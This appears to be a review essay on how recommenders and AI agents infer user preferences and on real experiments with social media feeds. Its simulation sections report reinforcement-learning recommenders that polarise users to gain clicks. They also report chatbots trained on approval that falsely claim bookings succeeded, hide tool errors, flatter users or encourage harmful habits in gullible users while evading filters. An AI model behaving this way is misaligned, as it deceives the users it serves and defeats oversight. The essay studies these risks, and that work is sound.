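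Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the long-run self's preferences as the user's "actual" ones. One objection is that this is paternalistic. People who say they want documentaries but then watch comedies may just be giving the respectable answer, and may have enjoyed the comedies. A platform that overrides their choices could be imposing its own idea of a good life.

A feed ranked by engagement isn't neutral, since it gives users whatever holds their attention when they act on impulse. Anwar and colleagues define enrichment as whatever users genuinely want to optimise, which may be their stated preferences. If users set the aim themselves, the platform follows their judgment instead of deciding for them what is good.

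In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) supports this view with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting to scroll, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want to scroll. For Frankfurt, people who act on a desire they reject are estranged from themselves. Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on uninformative behavioural signals.

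This is a good reply when users have said what they want and can change their minds. It is much weaker when an operator guesses at their considered wishes, because the operator may guess wrong and then discount any behaviour that contradicts the guess.

A more radical objection is that no settled self exists for a system to serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences through interaction rather than merely revealing them. Brown partly agrees, and gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She doesn't realise that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. But Brown maintains that some desires suit a person better than others, and that finding the right ones takes self-knowledge. If people do construct their preferences through interaction, a system could satisfy everything its users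 ask for because it had shaped what they ask for. Researchers have studied this possibility in simulations.

### What it takes to train a feed

Users can try to correct a feed by being careful about what they click. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows how much foresight this takes. In its model, the algorithm aims to maximise engagement, while the user's long-run self decides whether to start an item and their impulsive self decides how long to stay.

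Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Once the singer comes on, this person keeps listening, so the system learns to play more of the singer. To teach it otherwise, the listener has to turn the singer off each time and give up some real enjoyment.

If users with other tastes strongly influence what the algorithm plays by default, this sacrifice is worthwhile only for listeners who look far enough ahead:

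horizon > r<sub>b</sub> / (r<sub>b</sub> − r<sub>a</sub>)

The horizon is roughly the number of future interactions the user takes into account, r<sub>b</sub> is the reward from the better item, and r<sub>a</sub> is the reward from the tempting one. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the horizon must exceed 5 interactions. If the singer is worth 9.5, it must exceed 20. Users therefore have to look furthest ahead when the tempting item is nearly as good, which is also when each wrong recommendation loses them the least reward. Users with shorter horizons choose the tempting item, and the algorithm in effect aligns them with its objective.

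A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort, because users can signal without giving up the item entirely. Suppose the singer holds the listener's attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort. The required horizon then falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. X's feed has a signal of this kind and heavily penalises posts that users are predicted to mark "not interested". Shirali's model assumes, however, that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has correct information about how every type of user behaves.

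### Instructions compared with past choices

The language models behind shopping agents also depend on revealed preference, even though users instruct these agents in words. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that developers train these models on data about people's preferences and treat those preferences as a substitute for values.

People are also not very good at describing what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then make 13 similar choices. An agent given the earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an agent given the written instructions and 65% for one with no information about the person. Two past choices from the more informative questions predicted as well as the instructions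 did. Participants also had to pick which agent would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

Past choices therefore have a small advantage over instructions, at least for lotteries. But Ellis and Huang judged the agents by how well they predicted people's next choices, so correctly predicting a choice the person later regretted would still count as a success. They mention present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards, as a case for future research.

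### Whose preferences an agent's choices show

When an agent chooses for a user, its choices may also reflect its own preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on choices between investments with different risks and returns. It found stable, measurable preferences that may not be best for the person delegating the task.

*A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) shows how to separate an agent's preferences from its user's. In the paper's model, the agent follows the user's preferences with probability α and its own otherwise. In both cases, it picks each option with a probability proportional to that option's utility under those preferences. Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance, and calls the similarity between the two sets of preferences its alignment.

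Suppose that three vacuum cleaners, A, B and C, have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the user and 1, 2 and 3 for the agent, and that α is 0.5. The user alone would choose A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. The agent alone would choose A a sixth of the time, B a third of the time and C half the time. Together they choose each vacuum cleaner a third of the time, so the agent looks indifferent.

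Then C goes out of stock, and the agent chooses A 7 times in 15 and B 8 times in 15. An agent with a single set of preferences would still choose A and B equally often, so the change reveals a second set. An analyst who also knows the user's own choices can use the change to calculate α, and then work out what the agent prefers.

If an agent's choices match the user's exactly, we can't tell from those choices whether it shares the user's preferences or has quite different ones and complies perfectly. The difference matters because a small drop in compliance could do a lot of harm if the agent's preferences are opposed to the user's, but does none if they are the same.

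Outside the laboratory, an analyst may see only the agent's choices. With at least four options, these choices are generally enough to recover both sets of preferences the agent serves, but not to tell which set belongs to the user. An auditor could therefore show that a shop's agent was serving two conflicting interests, but not which one was the customer's.

An agent's choices can suggest that it has its own agenda when it does not. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an agent that may misinterpret the available options, and such an agent could choose badly even if its preferences match the user's. The two-selves problem also applies here, because Suleymanov's method takes the user's choices as the standard. An agent that perfectly copied an impulsive shopper would therefore show no sign of misalignment. And if the shopper's own choices mixed two sets of preferences, an agent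 that copied them faithfully would appear, from its choices alone, to have its own agenda.

Firms also have trouble interpreting choices made by agents. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) gives the example of two customers whose agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting. Both agents have done their job, but the platform cannot tell from the bookings whether to invest in soundproofing or transport links.

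Gupta tested this with 4,800 requests to two small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, which chose products for invented customers. Mini picked the best option 73% of the time and Nano 56%. Gupta then tried to infer from the types of product chosen which of two improvements the customers would value more, but none of the 36 comparisons gave a clear answer. Choices made by an algorithm that always picked the best option were no more informative.

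In a follow-up, the models reported the strongest preference in each customer's instructions, which settled three of nine comparisons for each model. A simple program that copied the preferences from the input settled seven. Gupta therefore proposes that firms keep a "decision receipt" that would separately record what the agent chose, what the customer asked for, what the agent inferred, and what the customer later confirmed.

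The experiment does not show that delegation destroys information, because it had no human participants and a larger sample might have settled more comparisons. Gupta also notes that human choices can be just as ambiguous. Receipts would give firms better evidence but could cost customers money, since a hotel that knows which guests badly want quiet can charge them more for it.

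## Simulations of agents that learn to influence their users

A system that learns from behaviour can misjudge what its users want. It can also change what they want and then satisfy the new wants very well. This change is called a preference shift, and it can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users, because testing whether a recommender learns to manipulate real people would be unethical.

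### Why changing the user can pay

Most of these studies use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that bring the most reward. The designer decides what is rewarded and how far into the future the system counts rewards. A myopic system counts only the next click, while a long-horizon system adds up clicks over many recommendations.

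Suppose a reader clicks on 30% of local news stories and 10% of celebrity gossip, but develops a taste for gossip after seeing five gossip stories and then clicks on 60% of it. Over 30 recommendations, a myopic system always shows local news and gets 9 clicks on average. A system that shows only gossip averages half a click from the first five stories and 15 from the other 25. A long-horizon system that has tried both will therefore learn to show gossip, whether or not the reader is glad of the change, because its reward depends only on clicks.

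The early loss is worth taking when

n > k × (r<sub>new</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) / (r<sub>new</sub> − r<sub>old</sub>)

Here n is the number of recommendations the system takes into account and k is the number needed to change the user. The click rates are r<sub>old</sub> for the user's existing taste, r<sub>low</sub> for the new material before the change, and r<sub>new</sub> for the same material after it. In the example, n has to be at least 9. If the change took 500 stories instead of five, n would have to be at least 834.

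Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that a platform may have more content for some tastes, and that strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse the problem with a causal influence diagram, a chart whose arrows show what affects what. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has the same record for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's interests,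 which past recommendations may have altered.

A recommendation can earn reward directly by getting a click, as the designers intended, or indirectly by changing the user's interests in a way that leads to more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when the indirect route exists and raises the expected reward. A system "exploits" user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on interests. This definition doesn't require harm, so a music service that learned to play people opera to get them to stream more of it later would also be tampering.

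To see whether a system would exploit the second route, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that chooses 30 articles for a user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever the system shows partisan users an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This effect is based on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

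The trained system spent roughly the first quarter of a session with left-wing users inferring their leanings, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it showed mostly left-wing articles in the second quarter and right-wing ones in the second half. It mostly recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, whose interests it could not change.

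This strategy can yield more clicks. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing articles yields 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles were enough to reach the 75% limit, they would yield one click and the remaining 20 recommendations would yield 15, for a total of 16.

The researchers had built this opportunity into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a standard learning method will find it. It did so consistently when they repeated the training. However, a crude rule that picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the system learned to tamper even though it could have done about as well without a strategy of polarising users. The similar reward also suggests that the operator would have lost little by preventing the tampering.

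One possible remedy is to reward the system for the engagement its choices would have received under the user's original interests. But someone who took up politics independently of the system would then keep getting a feed based on their old interests. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) considers a different danger, an operator that wants to change its users' opinions and rewards the system for doing so. Sparr's simulations include agents meant to polarise or depolarise users, but Sparr does not claim that operators do this now.

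### Separating natural changes from induced ones

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to estimate how a new recommender would change users before anyone deploys it. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network learns to infer the preferences behind each choice and how those preferences change over time. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it make recommendations to a user simulated by the network. The network predicts the user's choice and adds it to the user's history before the next recommendation.

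Carroll and colleagues then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes they are willing to trust. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call the natural shift, is how preferences would develop if the user saw random recommendations. If a user's main interest changes from gardening to gossip, gossip scores well by the user's current preferences but badly by the initial ones. The gap between the two scores measures the shift.

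In Carroll and colleagues' test, the simulated users gradually adopted preferences they expected to be easier to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes. The long-horizon system moved users strongly towards one such set of tastes, and the myopic system moved them the same way, but less.

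To discourage this, the researchers changed the reward to include how well each chosen item suited the user's initial and natural preferences as well as the current ones. The table gives the systems' total scores when they trained directly on the simulated users.

| System | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
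| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system produced 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but an operator that sells advertising might disagree. When they trained the systems on the learned user model instead, the penalty reduced engagement by only 14%.

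The learned model ranked the long-horizon systems correctly but overestimated the value of the harmful one. It estimated that system's value, measured by users' initial preferences, at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08, so an audit based on the model would have understated the damage.

The penalised systems predictably did better on the two safe-shift measures, because their training rewarded exactly those measures. It is less clear whether the measures track people's welfare. A random feed is a strange standard of what is natural, and a good recommendation that leads someone to a lifelong hobby also moves them away from that standard. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

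### A toy society with competing recommenders

Recommenders can also change how users treat each other. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) simulated a network of users who either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them, and who tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Users with a cheating neighbour may ask the recommender for a replacement. Carvalho counts these requests as engagement, so a recommender can raise engagement by introducing users to more cheats.

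Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximise requests and others to maximise the final number of cooperators. The engagement maximisers usually left few cooperators, except in a network of 30 users, where about half ended up cooperating under the best engagement maximiser.

Competition helped when users had a better recommender to switch to. In networks of 1,000 users, a recommender used as a stand-in for the engagement maximiser left only 6% of users cooperating when it had no competition. When 10% of users started with a recommender that suggested only cooperators, that recommender ended up with 56% of users and cooperation reached 47%. Users in these mixed networks also made almost six times as many requests, so engagement and cooperation rose together. But when the engagement maximiser competed only with users' own local searches, nobody ended up cooperating.

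Carvalho could not train systems on networks this large, so the competing recommenders followed simple fixed rules. Carvalho points out that a trained recommender might serve users well until it dominated the market and then exploit them. The simulated users could also see how well their neighbours were doing before copying their choice of recommender, which is much harder with a real feed.

### Chatbots trained on user approval

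Chatbots can influence users through what they write as well as what they recommend. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the process.

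In one setting, the chatbot was an assistant for booking flights, hotels, restaurants and events. Its booking tool always returned an error that users could not see, and users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the problem. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details without mentioning the error, or to talk users out of the booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

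Every user of the booking assistant was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The study's best-known result, that a model can target a small minority of users, comes from a separate setting in which users discussed problems such as gambling or violence. In that setting, the researchers described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and had them reward the model for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

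The model could also identify its targets without being told they were gullible. It learned faster when the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

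Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard:

- **Adding safety examples to the training data.** This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve scores on some safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data.** This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. It stopped the booking assistant from claiming false success, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from booking. The filter could see the failed bookings and had instructions to treat hidden errors as deception, yet it missed much of this subtler behaviour.

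Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "feedback gaming" because the model exploits weaknesses in how people give feedback, without necessarily changing what those people want. For example, a customer who is falsely told that a flight is booked still wants the flight.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model to comfort simulated users. Some of these users wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model could not tell which ones. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members judge who is at fault in a dispute. Before training, the model sided with at-fault posters 34% of the time. This rate rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of training users who wanted that reassurance.

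The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not, but it sided with both more often than before. Its endorsement of at-fault posters rose almost as much when they asked it to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as when they did not (13 points). When the model had access to users' goals during training, it instead learned to target validation-seekers, siding with them at least 96% of the time whether or not they were at fault. Hiding users' goals from a model may therefore protect vulnerable users from targeting, but it exposes everyone to more flattery. As in the earlier study, standard tests for sycophancy largely missed the change.

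### Training models to win sales and audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for an electronics product using its real Amazon description. Twenty simulated customers chose between them, and the model trained on the winning pitch. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. After this training, one pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

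The second version of Llama won about 56% of contests against the original model, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. That is about one more misleading pitch in every 300, which El and Zou report as a 14% rise. They report it alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the simpler training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

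Misleading content did not always increase along with sales or engagement. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with almost no gain in sales. On social media, disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but in Llama's it fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though Llama also gained engagement. El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that the trained model is also more persuasive to real buyers, but the test didn't measure whether the pitches deceived them.

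*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that language-model agents used strategic deception in simulated bargaining, and warns that training agents to maximise financial gain could lead to deception in real markets.

Meta has trained a chatbot on approval from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on these predictions received 28% more hearts. Users normally give a heart to only about one message in 1,000, so the increase was roughly three hearts per 10,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much of this training, models began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"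 to attract hearts. The test confirms that a model can learn to win more approval from real users, but it doesn't show that the model manipulated them or changed what they wanted.

### How far to trust invented users

Apart from Meta's live test and El and Zou's human comparisons, these results depend on simulated users that researchers wrote or generated with prompts. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that choices made in building a simulation strongly affect its results. Some of the choices here are plainly artificial. Williams and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that no real booking tool fails every time, as their simulated one does. They argue that harm is still possible if a small fraction of real users give feedback that rewards it. This is a reasonable defence of their warning, but it does not show how often such harm occurs.

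Language models may also make poor stand-ins for customers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares them with real purchase outcomes, and its title states one problem, which is that simulated customers don't leave. In the economic models of paid advice, the risk of losing customers is a main restraint on the adviser. A simulation without that risk could make manipulation look more profitable than it is.

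### Do real systems look far enough ahead?

A common objection is that deployed feeds optimise over horizons too short to learn to change their users. Carroll and colleagues agree that recommenders have traditionally been myopic, and the main models behind the feeds of X and LinkedIn predict responses to individual posts. Training over longer horizons is also technically difficult. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a signal partly because they correlate with users coming back, and warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

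Developers are working on recommenders that optimise over longer periods. Carroll and colleagues describe long-term optimisation as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook has begun to use reinforcement learning in its recommendation systems. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) trains a recommender to optimise whole sessions, though so far in a simulator. A session is much shorter than the months over which someone's tastes might change.

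A short horizon also protects users only partly. The myopic system in Carroll and colleagues' simulation still shifted preferences, and the booking assistant learned to deceive in two-turn conversations. The objection applies most strongly to slow, deliberate changes to what people want, and only weakly to flattery or false confirmations that win approval immediately.

An operator can also lengthen the horizon without changing the model, by tuning the ranking weights in live experiments, as Instagram does. If one set of weights gradually gave people a habit of returning every day, a long enough experiment that counted daily users would favour those weights, even though the model only predicts the next action. None of these simulations tests this slower process, and only experiments on real users can show whether it produces lasting changes.

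## Experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can study how feeds affect real users by asking them what they think of the posts they see, or by altering their feeds and checking whether the users change in response. Platforms run such experiments but choose which results to publish, so independent researchers often use browser extensions, small programs that record or rearrange a web page on the user's own computer.

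### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two feeds that Twitter (now X) offered in February 2023. One ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and the other showed tweets from accounts the user followed, newest first. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, recruited 806 American users, and collected the first ten tweets in each feed for every user.

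Participants then rated these tweets in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author was, reported how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the author was and whether the tweet expressed hostility to the other side.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD in anger would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. For a difference of 0.06 SD, the figure would be 52%.

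| Rating | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's partisanship | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

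Users rated the engagement feed slightly higher overall, but they were less keen on the political tweets it chose. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted from political content. This is what one would expect if people scroll on impulse but answer surveys more reflectively. Another possible explanation is that people like political tweets less when they come from strangers, since the engagement feed included tweets from accounts that users did not follow.

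In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets, ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and kept each user's ten highest-scoring tweets. The tweets in this feed were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, and they made readers happier.

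But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This suggests that users objected more to hostility towards their own side than to hostility in general. A feed that gave people what they asked for could therefore show them fewer opposing views than a feed ranked by engagement.

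The ranking could choose from only about twenty tweets per user, though, and the engagement algorithm had picked roughly half of them, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Many tweets also tied because there were only three main scores. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. A platform might therefore be able to respect stated preferences and still limit hostility, provided it has enough acceptable posts to choose from.

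The audit measured people's reactions straight after each tweet, so it does not show whether the bad feelings last. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Training a feed on survey answers

A platform can ask people about a few posts and train a model to predict how people would answer about the rest. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes several examples. A 2019 paper documented that YouTube used predicted survey answers in its ranking, and Facebook has built models to predict whether people would call a post "worth your time".

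In January 2026, Meta described a newer version for Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. Each day, Meta asks a random share of viewers "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta trains a small model to predict whether a viewer would answer favourably. The model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what the viewer will do, so the system still relies heavily on engagement to predict who would be satisfied. Its score becomes another term in the ranking formula, giving good matches a modest boost and moving poor ones down.

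Meta's earlier rules of thumb appear to have been poor at identifying people's interests. Meta reports that when those rules marked a video as a match, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches were still wrong. Meta also reports that in a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

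Meta ran this test itself, and one of its measures of success was the kind of survey rating that the model had learned to predict. The rise in ratings shows that the method worked as intended, but not that users were better off, since a video that matches someone's interests perfectly can still keep them up until two in the morning. Meta also presents higher retention, meaning that more people keep coming back, as a main achievement of the new model, but higher retention also benefits an advertising business.

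*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of users' "true satisfaction". Even if the answers do reflect satisfaction, people can be satisfied with something that does them no good. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* ("SoMe" means social media) describes an experiment by Burton and colleagues that shows the difference between satisfaction and benefit. The researchers had 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts about political and social topics. They then asked another 1,000 people for their beliefs on those topics, showed them feeds of three posts, and asked again.

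One algorithm chose posts that people with the same politics had approved of, much as a personalised engagement feed does. Participants called these posts more insightful, but their beliefs became less accurate and more polarised than under any other algorithm in the experiment. An algorithm that favoured posts likely to improve the group's accuracy did better on factual questions. The experiment used three posts on a made-up feed, so the results may not apply to years of Facebook use. It does show that a survey about how informative a feed seems can favour one that leaves people with less accurate beliefs.

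### Switching the algorithm on and off

Academics working with Meta changed real Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that replacing the ranked feeds with chronological ones changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less. It had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Related experiments with Meta, which removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

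Switching an algorithm off reveals only the effects that disappear without it. Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested switching X's algorithm on as well as off in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. Of the 4,965 American users who completed the experiment, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had used the chronological feed. The researchers paid each person to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, so some people in each group switched and others did not.

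| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (SD) | Algorithm switched off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigations into Trump were unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
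| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those told to switch said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those told to stay. An unfavourable view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was also more common among those told to switch (40.9%) than among those told to stay (33.4%). These are sizeable changes for seven weeks, but people did not change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one. The changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

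Sample size alone does not explain the lack of a reverse effect. The group that had started with the algorithm had 3,759 people, and the other had 1,206. If switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on, the larger group's combined attitudes would have moved by −0.12 SD. The estimate was +0.02 SD, with a margin of error small enough to rule out −0.12.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts (17.1% vs. 14.6% of posts), more posts from political activists (27.3% vs. 21.5%), and far fewer from news organisations (11.3% vs. 26.7%). Some users who switched to the algorithmic feed then followed accounts they had discovered there. By the end, 11.7% of users who switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who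 stayed on the chronological feed.

Following an account also puts its posts into the chronological feed. The researchers checked what each person's chronological feed would have shown after the seven weeks. It contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched. Long-standing users of the algorithm presumably went through the same process years earlier. When they turned the algorithm off, they still followed the accounts they had found through it, so much of its influence remained.

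This could also explain why the Meta experiments found no political effect. It fits experiments in which people stopped using Facebook too, because leaving a platform removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. One such experiment, in 2018, reduced polarisation. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral baseline. Some accounts in the chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues collected were probably there because the algorithm had suggested them, so their audit may have understated the algorithm's influence.

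The explanation depends on comparing two different groups, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. People who had been using the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as how much control they like. The finding on followed accounts is also less certain than the finding on attitudes, because only 556 people in the smaller group shared their account names.

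The simulations of recommenders showed that a system can gain by changing its users, and in this experiment X's real feed changed people's opinions. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so the political changes may have been a by-product of choosing popular posts rather than something the algorithm had learned to cause. Gauthier and colleagues worked from outside the company, so they could measure what the algorithm promoted but could not determine why. They also note that the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner.

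### Re-ranking posts without the platform's help

Researchers have to build their own algorithm to find out what a better one might do, because neither of X's own feeds shows this. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did so in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, using an extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarisation means hostility towards people who support another party, as distinct from disagreement over policy.

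A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility, including support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship and distrust of other people. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. They then ran two experiments during the 2024 US election campaign, with 1,256 users in total. They left the feeds unchanged for three days, then spent seven days moving hostile posts far down the feeds of one treatment group and adding hostile posts to the feeds of another.

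On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Removing hostile posts also reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4 in short surveys inside the feed. When participants looked back on the week in the final survey, there was no significant difference in their emotions.

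Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect was probably small, but their experiment was not large enough to show this. Users who were shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. That rate is more than a third lower, a difference that would concern any platform, but with so few participants it could have been due to chance.

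Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) collected comments from two outside experts. Both praised the researchers for finding a way to experiment on X without its permission. They also pointed out that the participants were volunteers using the web version during a heated campaign, and that the study measured only short-term effects.

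### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same approach on a larger scale. They changed people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election and analysed data from 9,386 people. Each person got either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Three came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two.

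"Bridging" in the table refers to qualities that help people understand each other across political divides, such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning. The experience score combines answers to questions about the previous two weeks, including whether people made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or saw something that affected them badly. A negative number means a worse experience.

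| Algorithm | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Well-being (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move bridging posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Move bridging posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of each party | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
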